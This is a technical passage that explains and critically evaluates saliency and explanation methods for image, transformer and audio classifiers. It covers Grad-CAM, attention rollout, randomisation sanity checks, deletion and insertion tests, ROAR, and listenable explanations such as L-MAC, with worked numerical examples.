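
L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

where ReLU sets negative values to zero.

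In a small example, two feature maps each cover a two-by-two grid of positions. One map has a response of 4 to a pointed ear at the top left, and the other has a response of 2 to snow at the bottom right. All other responses are zero. For the class "husky", the slopes at the four positions of the ear map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.5, and the snow map's slopes average −0.25. The heatmap's value at the top left is then 0.5 × 4 = 2. At the bottom right it is −0.25 × 2 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the husky heatmap shows only the ear.

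For "wolf", suppose the averages are −0.1 and 0.6. The ear now gets zero and the snow gets 1.2. The picture and the model are the same, but the highlighted area has moved because the class is different.

The software then enlarges the grid to cover the picture. The networks Selvaraju and colleagues used had a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The smooth edges of a highlighted area in a Grad-CAM heatmap come from this enlargement and don't show where the evidence ends. In a vision transformer, the grid of patch tokens can take the place of the feature maps.

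Averaging the slopes also discards information about position. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each response by its own slope, so the ear in the example gets 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 instead of 2. The difference matters more when a feature counts for the class in one part of the picture and against it in another.

ReLU can leave the map blank. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found all-zero Grad-CAM maps mostly on images of the class "None". Any small change to such an image produced an unrelated map, which lowered a score meant to measure stability. It is therefore better to count blank maps separately when averaging test results.

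### Attention rollout

A transformer already computes attention weights that look like an explanation. Many image transformers have an extra class token, which collects information from the patches and feeds the final classifier. The last layer's attention shows how heavily the class token weights each patch token. But by that layer, each patch token also contains information from other patches.

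Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer adds its result to what the token already held, and rollout represents this by mixing the attention matrix W (averaged over the heads) with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers, with the last layer on the left, and reads the row for the class token.

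Suppose a model has two layers, a class token and two patches, P and Q. In the first layer, P gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to Q, while the class token and Q attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.8 to P and nothing to Q. A map of the last layer's attention would show P at 0.8 and Q at 0.

With rollout, the class token's row in the second layer becomes 0.6 for itself, 0.4 for P and 0 for Q. P's row in the first layer becomes 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for Q. Multiplying the weights along each route gives P a score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and Q a score of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Q's score now reflects the content that reached the class token through P.

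Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. In a model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, they blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect. Rollout's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention. On a sentiment model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09. They warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions, such as treating attention weights as shares of information that add up linearly from layer to layer.

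The rollout formula doesn't use the class, so an image gets the same map whether the question is "why dog?" or "why cat?". The map also doesn't distinguish attention that counted for the class from attention that counted against it.

### Gradient-weighted rollout

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, add the class by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

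Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where A is now one head's raw attention, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ keeps the positive ones. Starting with R = I, every layer updates the scores by

R ← R + Ā R

and the class token's row of R again gives the heatmap. In the example, suppose more attention from the class token to P would raise the husky score and lower the wolf score. P then gets credit on the husky map, and so can Q through P, but neither gets any on the wolf map.

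| Map | What it uses | Does it depend on the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope of the score at each pixel | In the formula, but often barely in practice |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by average slopes | Yes |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights from all layers | No |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Attention weights multiplied by their slopes | Yes |

### Randomising the model

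By 2018 researchers had many such methods and mostly compared them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests based on the idea that a map explaining what a model has learned should change when that learning is absent.

The first test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues worked back from the output towards the input, taking 17 stages for the large image classifier Inception v3, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new model on them. That model can memorise the training images (theirs reached over 95 per cent accuracy on them) but does no better than chance on new ones. If its heatmaps look like those of the model trained on the correct labels, the method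 isn't showing the link between images and labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, even though its maps are sharper and more attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps to get finer detail, also failed.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The map still correlated with the original when the signs of its values were ignored, but the correlation fell to about zero almost at once when they were included. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are random. A viewer who looks only at the map's brightness could easily mistake it for an explanation.

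Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. Its output looked much like some of the heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The researchers found a possible cause in a network with one layer of filters. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are positive. That pattern stays the same throughout an area of uniform brightness and changes at an edge, so the gradient map traces edges even if the filters are random.

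### Problems with randomisation tests

A heatmap may look the same for a trained and an untrained model even when the method that produced it is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so the heatmap should highlight the digit for a trained model and may well do so for an untrained one.

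They therefore built tasks in which trained and random networks should produce different maps. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the photograph example it highlighted only the espresso after training. The method had failed the original test partly because of the pictures used.

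The way researchers compare the maps can also favour bad ones. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a common measure of image similarity gives very low values when one map is pure noise. A method that produced random speckles would therefore appear highly sensitive to the model's weights. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the fall in the model's score.

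Randomising the weights may also leave much of the model's behaviour in place. Some networks have skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in one such network and found that its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. A faithful map of the altered network should then resemble the original map. They advise using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

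The test is still informative when used this way. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports correlations between the maps before and after randomisation of 1.000 for Eigen-CAM and 0.920 for LayerCAM, even though the randomised network could no longer classify anything. The correlation of 1.000 means that the Eigen-CAM maps did not depend on anything the randomisation changed. The LayerCAM figure is harder to judge because of Binder and colleagues' point about what survives in the network.

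### Deletion and insertion curves

A map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. *RISE* (2018) introduced two tests, deletion and insertion, that check the map's ranking of the pixels against the model's output. In deletion, the tester removes pixels from most to least important and records the class probability after each step. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the probability curve. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

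Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the full picture and 0.10 for an empty one. The tester compares a heatmap with a random order of pixels:

| Share of pixels removed or added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, heatmap | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
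| Insertion, heatmap | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Each area is the sum of four strips. The first strip of the heatmap's deletion curve has a width of 0.25 and an average height of (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65, which gives 0.1625. The other three add 0.075, 0.0375 and 0.025, for a total of 0.30. This total means little unless it is compared with the 0.55 for the random order, because the areas also depend on the model's confidence and on what replaces the deleted parts of the input.

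A vision-language model writes an answer instead of giving one class probability. *Saliency-R1* (2026) adapts the tests by measuring the likelihood the model assigns to its original answer as pixels are removed or restored. It rescales this likelihood using the values for the blank and full images, so that different answers are comparable.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that deletion tends to favour sharp maps, while insertion tends to favour more spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. In a comparison on bird photographs in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), Grad-CAM had the best deletion score of nine methods (9.1, against 16.1 for SOP), but SOP had the best insertion score (93.8, against 80.3 for Grad-CAM). A method that gives a whole wing one score is also at a disadvantage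 against one that picks out the few pixels the model is most sensitive to.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how consistent such scores are. They tested four heatmap methods and an edge detector on a small image classifier. The product of gradient and input scored best when they replaced the most important pixels with the average colour, but a version of SHAP scored best when they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, which should be the same test in reverse, the edge detector was among the best.

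They attribute the edge detector's success to the low scores it gives large areas of plain colour, since painting those areas over with an average removes little information. Every test should therefore include both an edge detector and a random order for comparison, because a heatmap that can't beat both hasn't been shown to reflect the model.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the methods ranked in the same order on every image. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance agreement. Values under 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, so a method with the best average score can easily produce the worst map for a particular image. They studied one model and one set of images, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

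In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with a gradient-weighted rollout on four transformers, using images of blood cells and breast ultrasound. They conclude that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but not all their scores support this. On blood cells, rollout had the better deletion area for a model called Swin, at 0.60 against 0.82 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Grad-CAM's clearest lead was on another model, DINO, where its insertion area was 0.75 against 0.45 for rollout (higher is better).

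### Removing and retraining

When a score falls after deletion, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may just be reacting to an image unlike those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to separate these explanations with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester computes a heatmap for every image in the dataset, removes the highest-ranked share of pixels from each, and trains a new model on the altered images so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones could not supply.

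On artificial data with known informative inputs, accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75 per cent of the inputs had been removed, when the removal reached the informative ones. Some popular methods did poorly on real images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better. Smoothing another method's maps brought its result close to Grad-CAM's, so part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from removing whole areas, which a network can't fill in from neighbouring pixels.

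ROAR takes a lot of computation because training varies from run to run. The original benchmark trains five models for each method and each share of pixels removed, so comparing four methods at five shares means training 100 models. ROAR also can't assess the heatmap for a single image.

More fundamentally, ROAR measures what a new model could learn, which may differ from what the original model used. If a wolf's ears and muzzle are each enough to identify it, the original model may rely only on the ears. A correct heatmap would highlight the ears, but a model retrained without them could use the muzzle and lose no accuracy. The paper acknowledges that accuracy might not drop until all the redundant inputs are removed.

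Filling the gaps with one fixed value can also reveal the label through the shape of the gap. Suppose a heatmap follows the outline of each animal, and the tester paints that area grey. The retrained model then sees wolf-shaped and husky-shaped grey patches and can learn the label from the shape. Its accuracy stays high, which makes a good heatmap look bad. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that later research showed fixed values can confound such tests, which led to methods such as ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD uses replacements that stay closer to the images the model knows, so the inputs are less strange. But the result of a test with realistic fillings still depends on how much of the original evidence the filling restores.

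### Planting a shortcut

None of these tests has a correct heatmap to compare with. Researchers can create one by building a dataset in which they control what the model has to use. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit in such pictures and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy, which would be impossible without using the right object. The gradient maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

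Both networks are essential. A map might highlight the shape for the second network only because the heatmap method tends to highlight shapes, as the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues showed for five methods. If the map also highlights the shape for the network that reads digits, it isn't showing what the model has learned to rely on.

In a practical version for the bird-watching app, the tester would add a small coloured tag to most of the robin photographs in the training set and train one model on that set. A control model would be trained with the same tag appearing equally often on every species. Before making any heatmaps, the tester should add the tag to photographs of other birds and check that the first model now classifies them as robins, to confirm that it learned the shortcut. The heatmap should then highlight the tag far more for the first model than for the control.

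Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that success on data with known answers doesn't necessarily generalise to real data, so a heatmap method that passes this test may still fail on the model someone wants to explain. A planted tag is small, obvious and in one place, while a real shortcut may be a faint difference in contrast across the whole scan. A method's failure to find the tag is therefore more informative than its success.

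### Seven methods on breast scans

The September 2026 study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the set-up of a deletion test can matter. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each of one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a transformer on 792 samples, used 114 for validation and kept 116 for testing. The model processes a scan as a series of slices and then combines them.

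The comparison covered seven heatmap methods. Two use attention alone: the last layer's attention and attention rollout. The other five also use gradients and are class-specific: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, gradient-weighted rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR. The last two are further ways of combining attention and gradients.

For the five class-specific methods, Poolpol and colleagues ran deletion with four replacements. Black and white were fixed values far outside the range of brightness in the test scans. A third option used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the removed patches inside the transformer so that the other tokens receive nothing from them. It has much the same purpose as dropping patches from the list. These are some of the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better:

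| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (0.340 to 0.353 for the method and 0.348 to 0.363 for random). With attention masking, the gap is 0.176, about 20 times as large.

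Poolpol and colleagues attribute the small gap to the strangeness of the altered scans. If a few extreme black patches are enough to disrupt the model, its confidence collapses wherever they are, so the order of removal hardly matters. The scores with black patches fit this explanation. They are all between 0.346 and 0.358, and a model that had stopped responding to the scan would probably score near 0.333, the average of three class probabilities that sum to 1. Under attention masking, the remaining patches look normal, so the model keeps much of its confidence until the important ones are removed.

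The black fill seems to fail because it lies so far outside the range of real scans. Darkness alone doesn't explain the failure, since filling with the darkest value in the scan separated the best method from random by 0.153, almost as much as masking did.

The leading method also changed with the replacement. Gradient-weighted rollout was just ahead with black, Grad-CAM led with white and with the darkest value, and the two tied under masking. When Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30 per cent of removals under masking, gradient-weighted rollout led with 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117 (lower is better). On insertion, Grad-CAM led with 0.637 against 0.621 (higher is better). The researchers conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the protocol. First place does, but the gaps between these two methods are small, their intervals overlap, and they were the top two with every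 replacement. HiResCAM changed more, from slightly worse than random with black to clearly better than random with masking.

### Comparing maps with and without a class

Deletion measures the model's confidence in one class. A Grad-CAM map made for "malignant" can rank the patches that support "malignant" first, while attention rollout gives the same ranking for all three labels. Grad-CAM may therefore beat rollout because it uses the class, even if it doesn't trace the computation any better.

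Poolpol and colleagues removed this advantage by averaging each gradient-based map over the three classes, using the size of the gradients but not their sign. Under attention masking, gradient-weighted rollout went from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with plain rollout at 0.413 and the last layer's attention at 0.407, so most of its lead had come from class information. Grad-CAM went from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random score of 0.512. The averaging itself may have caused some of that loss, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim it is the best way to remove the class information.

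Someone who asks "why malignant and not benign?" still needs a class-specific map. The separate comparison matters when choosing between methods, because the gradient-based ones are given the class to explain, which would give them an advantage in a combined ranking.

The study covers a single task and one type of transformer, and the model was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a heatmap should be as faithful to a weak model as to a strong one. That is reasonable, but deletion curves have less room to differ when the model's confidence starts low, and a better model could change the ranking of the methods. The paper also gives GMAR's deletion area under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, so that score is uncertain. Finally, nobody knows what the correct heatmaps were, so the results don't show which test is right. Poolpol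 and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely, which is a good argument.

### A minimum set of tests

Before relying on a heatmap method for a particular model, a tester should do at least the following:

1. Make maps for two different classes on the same images. If they are nearly identical, they can't explain why the model chose one class over the other.
2. Randomise the model's weights and check that the map changes, with its signs included if it has any. Treat the result as pass or fail.
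3. Run deletion and insertion with two replacements, one of them attention masking or dropped patches if the model allows it. Include a random order and an edge detector, and report the confidence intervals.
4. Plant a shortcut in similar data, confirm that the model uses it, and compare its maps with those of a control model.

ROAR is worth adding when comparing methods across a whole dataset, if the budget allows for repeated retraining. For a single important decision, the tester should also run deletion on the image in question, since averages are weak evidence about individual maps.

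A method that passes all four tests can still produce a wrong map for the next scan, and even a correct map shows only where the evidence is. Deletion can miss evidence that the model used. If either of two lesions is enough for "malignant", removing one may change nothing, although the model used both. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the model is right. If a model diagnoses cancer from a pen mark, a faithful heatmap will highlight the pen mark.

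## Making explanations that can be heard

Heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM also work on sound classifiers, because most of these treat a spectrogram as an image. But the heatmaps are much harder to read. Anyone can see a dog highlighted in a photograph, but few people can recognise a bark highlighted on a spectrogram. Even trained viewers may struggle, because a single note appears as several lines at different heights and overlapping sounds occupy the same area. *AudioMNIST* (2018), a study of classifiers for spoken digits, found it hard to match the highlighted areas to phonemes.

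The alternative is to play the part of the recording that influenced the model's output. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home monitor that reports an alarm while a dog barks and a baby cries. If the explanation plays the alarm on its own, the resident immediately knows which sound it refers to. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that many audio methods still present their results as pictures or numbers.

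### Why a spectrogram can't simply be played back

A spectrogram records the strength of each frequency in each short window of sound, but not its phase, which is the point in its cycle that the wave has reached when the window starts. Rebuilding the waveform requires both strength and phase.

Many classifiers also use a compressed version called a mel spectrogram. A window of 400 measurements splits exactly into 201 frequencies, which are 40 hertz apart if the recording has 16,000 measurements per second. The mel version combines these into, say, 64 bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. If a band adds the energies of two neighbouring frequencies, it holds 4 whether they were 3 and 1 or 2 and 2, so the original energies can't be recovered from the mel spectrogram alone. Software can guess a waveform that fits, but the listener then hears that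 guess instead of the original sound.

### Earlier audible explanations

*AudioMNIST* uses 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits and a heatmap method called layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the inputs so that the total stays the same. The researchers also turned the resulting input scores into sounds they called audible heatmaps. In a user study, people found the audible heatmaps easier to interpret than the visual ones.

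The researchers also tested whether a classifier that identifies the speaker's sex relied on pitch, as its maps suggested. When they rescaled the pitch of the recordings, accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The classifier was therefore mostly giving the opposite label, which is strong evidence that it relied on pitch.

Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification*, turned Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps into filters that let through the parts of a recording that, according to the maps, contributed to the classifier's decision. A clip made this way can only be as faithful as the map behind it, and a listener can't hear whether the map is wrong. Guided backpropagation did badly in a test in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers.

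audioLIME plays the separated sources with the highest scores, but it needs a separator for the sounds in question. Parekh and colleagues wanted a method for everyday noises, where no such list of sources exists. Their system, Listen to Interpret, learns its own building blocks with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram X as

X ≈ W H

Each column of W is a sound pattern, a fixed mix of frequencies, and each row of H shows how strongly one pattern is present at each moment. The researchers first learned a dictionary of 100 patterns from the training recordings. They then trained a small network, the interpreter, to predict H from the activity of the classifier's last three convolutional blocks. They trained the interpreter to make the product WH match the recording's spectrogram, to keep few patterns active at once, and to let a simple layer on top of H reproduce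 the classifier's output.

That top layer supplies the relevance scores. Suppose the classifier labels a recording "dog", and three patterns have average activations of 2 (bark), 3 (hum) and 1 (whistle). Multiplying these by their weights for "dog", 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, gives contributions of 1.8, 0.3 and −0.5. Dividing by the largest gives scores of 1, 0.17 and −0.28. With a threshold of 0.1, the explanation clip contains the bark and the hum, and with a threshold of 0.3 it contains only the bark. The system rebuilds the chosen patterns as sound using the phases of the original recording.

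Parekh and colleagues tested this on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sound. Removing the chosen patterns lowered the classifier's probability for its label by a median of 0.113 at a threshold of 0.1, but by only 0.002 at 0.9. Removing the same number of random patterns lowered it by less than 0.0001. The chosen patterns therefore mattered more than random ones, but with a median fall of only 0.113, much of the evidence for the label probably remained. The relevance scores also come from the interpreter, which imitates the classifier but gave the same top label in only 65.7 per cent of recordings.

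Fifteen listeners then compared the clips with those from SLIME on New York street recordings. They preferred Listen to Interpret for music, dogs and alert signals, preferred SLIME for machinery impacts, and had no clear preference for the other classes. The test used only recordings in which the predicted class was correct and audible, so it doesn't show how well the clips explain mistakes. Parekh and colleagues say that an understandable explanation is not necessarily faithful. A follow-up, *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023), extends the approach to classifiers designed to be interpretable.

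### Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, dropped the dictionary. Their method, L-MAC, gets round the problem of compressed spectrograms by placing its mask on the full one:

1. Compute the full spectrogram and store the phases.
2. Compress the spectrogram as usual and run the classifier on it.
3. Feed the activity of the classifier's four deepest layers into a decoder. This is a second network, and it outputs a mask the size of the full spectrogram.
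4. Multiply the full spectrogram by the mask.
5. Combine the result with the stored phases to produce a waveform.

The classifier never changes. During training, the researchers compress the masked spectrogram, run the classifier on it and adjust the decoder to minimise

α L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − β L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + R(M)

Here X is the full spectrogram, M is the mask, f is the classifier (including the compression), and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The label y is the classifier's choice for the whole recording, right or wrong, so the method can also explain errors. L is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives y. The constants α and β set the weight of each term.

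The first term is small when the classifier still assigns its original label to the sound the mask keeps. The second term has a minus sign, so the total falls when the classifier no longer assigns that label to the sound the mask removes. R(M) is a penalty that grows with the sum of the mask's values.

Suppose a classifier labels a recording "dog", and α and β are both 1. One mask keeps the barking, so p is 0.80 for the sound it keeps and 0.05 for the rest. The first two terms give 0.22 − 3.00 = −2.78. Another mask misses half the barks, and p is 0.60 for the kept sound and 0.50 for the rest. The same terms give 0.51 − 0.69 = −0.18, which is higher and therefore worse.

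A third mask keeps the entire recording. If p is 0.90 for the full recording and 0.02 for the silence that remains, the total is 0.11 − 3.91 = −3.80, the best of the three, even though this mask explains nothing. The penalty R(M) keeps the mask small. Paissan and colleagues describe the second term as a push towards smaller masks, but here it favours the largest one.

An optional tuning stage also penalizes the difference between the masked spectrogram and the original (or the clean recording, if the researchers had added noise). This makes the clip sound more natural but could also bring back irrelevant sound, so Paissan and colleagues apply the penalty only to recordings where the mask already resembles the strong parts of the spectrogram.

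### The L-MAC experiments

Paissan and colleagues trained a convolutional classifier on ESC-50 recordings with added background noise. It correctly classified 75 and 78 per cent of the recordings in two held-out groups. They tested L-MAC on noisy recordings from these groups and on mixtures of two recordings, which were not used to train the decoder. Their main measure is the share of cases in which the classifier assigns its label higher confidence when given only the masked sound than when given the full sound.

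| Method | Confidence rose: noisy recordings | Confidence rose: mixtures | Listeners' rating: new mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 36.25% | 60.63% | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, tuned for sound quality | Not reported | 45.87% | 67.2 |
| Listen to Interpret | 1.63% | 5.00% | 50.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.50% | 14.12% | Not rated |

The figures for noisy recordings may be half of what they should be. The paper also measures how concentrated and how complex the maps are, and for nearly every method both values on noisy recordings are almost exactly half those on mixtures. For L-MAC, concentration is 0.47 on noisy recordings and 0.94 on mixtures, and complexity is 4.71 and 9.61. An averaging error would explain this, although the paper doesn't mention one. If the figures were doubled, L-MAC would still lead Grad-CAM by the same ratio.

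In the listening test, 15 people rated clips from 0 to 100. On five new mixtures, L-MAC averaged 64.0 and Listen to Interpret 50.8. On four recordings that Listen to Interpret's makers had chosen for its website, the gap was smaller, 59.1 to 55.1.

Tuning raised the rating on the new mixtures from 64.0 to 67.2. It also cut, from 60.63 to 45.87 per cent, the share of mixtures in which confidence rose. Listeners therefore slightly preferred clips that did worse on the test of the classifier. Someone who chose the settings by listening alone would have picked the less faithful version.

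### How strong is the evidence for L-MAC?

Several of the measures are close to the decoder's training objectives. The first term of the loss raises the classifier's confidence in the masked sound, and the main measure counts how often that confidence rises. The second term encourages the score to drop when the masked part is missing, and another measure is the size of that drop. The test recordings were new, so the decoder had learned something general. But the comparison with Grad-CAM is uneven, because Grad-CAM had no such training.

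Confidence can also rise because the mask removes noise, which may explain part of L-MAC's result on clips with added white noise. When Paissan and colleagues added the noise, the classifier was right only 38.6 per cent of the time, yet its confidence rose on 83.62 per cent of L-MAC's clips.

The size of the mask also matters, because a mask that keeps the whole recording never lowers the classifier's confidence or changes its label, and so scores perfectly on two of the measures. L-MAC's masks in the white-noise test had an average value of only 0.06, compared with 0.18 for Grad-CAM. Removing what they highlighted lowered the classifier's score by 0.33, while removing everything lowered it by 0.34. This is better evidence than the rise in confidence, because such a small part of the spectrogram accounted for nearly the whole effect.

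The listening test provides little evidence about faithfulness. The researchers told participants the predicted class, then asked how well the clip matched the part of the recording associated with that class, taking sound quality into account. Participants knew nothing about the classifier beyond this prediction, so they could only judge whether the explanation was plausible.

Paissan and colleagues also ran ROAR and the randomisation test. In ROAR, accuracy fell faster when they removed the parts that L-MAC ranked highest than when they removed random parts. In the randomisation test, L-MAC's masks soon stopped resembling the originals, but Grad-CAM's maps hardly changed. Grad-CAM had passed this test on image classifiers, so success with photographs is not enough reason to trust a method with sound.

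L-MAC's success on the randomisation test is less informative than it looks. Its decoder learned from the activity of one trained classifier. Randomising the classifier's weights produces activity unlike anything in the decoder's training data, so the mask would probably change even if the original mask had been a poor explanation.

### Cleaner clips and labels in free text

L-MAC reuses the phases of the original recording. If the sounds of a dog and a car overlap, those phases belong to the combined sound, so a clip of the dog may contain audible distortions. In *LMAC-TD*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) avoid this by producing the waveform directly. They add parts of SepFormer, a transformer for separating overlapping sounds, and train the system with much the same loss as L-MAC.

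With LMAC-TD, the classifier's confidence rose in 69.75 per cent of cases on noisy recordings, compared with the 36.25 per cent reported for L-MAC. On mixtures, the two were almost equal, at 59.50 and 60.63 per cent. The older figures appear to have been halved, which could explain the difference. Doubling L-MAC's 36.25 per cent would give 72.5, and LMAC-TD's concentration and complexity scores are nearly the same in both conditions. LMAC-TD's advantage is more likely to be how its explanations sound. In a test with 19 listeners and nine recordings, its two best versions had higher average ratings than L-MAC, including L-MAC's tuned version.

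A mask can score well without using the classifier's internal activity. The network that makes the mask normally receives a blend of that activity and the encoded recording, but Mancini and colleagues also tested a version that received only the recording. Confidence still rose in 46.5 per cent of the noisy recordings, and the drop after removing the clip was 0.42, the same as for the full method. This version had learned during training which sounds usually raise the classifier's confidence, so it could produce a convincing clip without information about how the classifier had processed that particular recording. Adding the internal activity improved the results, but a good score doesn't prove that an explanation depends on that activity.

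L-MAC needs a fixed list of labels. A zero-shot classifier accepts any label written as text, and one called CLAP does this by turning the recording and each text prompt into vectors and choosing the most similar prompt. Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers*, adapted L-MAC to CLAP. Their decoder takes both the prompt and the recording's internal activity. The main term of its loss is

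Σ | C − t · f(M ⊙ X) |

where t is the prompt's vector, f(M ⊙ X) is the vector for the masked recording, and C is the similarity before masking. The sum runs over pairs of prompts and recordings. Further terms keep the mask small and make the masks for two prompts differ more when the prompts have less in common.

In one example, the researchers gave the system a recording of a cat and asked it to explain the label "glass breaking". The mask was empty, which is sensible because the recording was not similar to that label. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produced the same map for "glass breaking" as for "cat".

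On clean ESC-50 recordings, masking the full spectrogram raised CLAP's confidence in 43.35 per cent of cases, against 32.50 per cent for Grad-CAM++. With speech mixed in, the new method did worse than Grad-CAM++, at 25.73 against 34.13 per cent. One of the other measures seems unreliable. Removing the highlighted part lowered the probability by 0.78 for both the new method and SmoothGrad, a gradient method, but SmoothGrad's masks were almost empty, with an average value of 0.0001. Since removing almost nothing had the same effect, the drop can't be due to the loss of the highlighted sound.

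### Making the clip part of the decision

L-MAC and Listen to Interpret produce a clip after the classifier has chosen its label. Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnomSep* that the classifier may not give the same label when given only the clip. In L-MAC's test on audio mixtures, the classifier gave the same label in 81 per cent of cases.

Their own security monitoring system works in the opposite order. It learns a dictionary of normal sounds at a site, separates out whatever the dictionary can't reproduce, and refines the result with a neural network. The anomaly score is the average energy of the separated waveform. If the system raises an alarm, the guard hears the same waveform that produced the score.

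This makes clear which sound the score measures, but not why the system treated that sound as abnormal. An unusual voice may end up in the clip because the dictionary represents voices poorly, and the refining network may not correct the mistake. The design suits a task where loudness after separation is a reasonable score, but it can't explain an existing classifier that works in some other way.

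### Testing heatmaps by removing frequency bands

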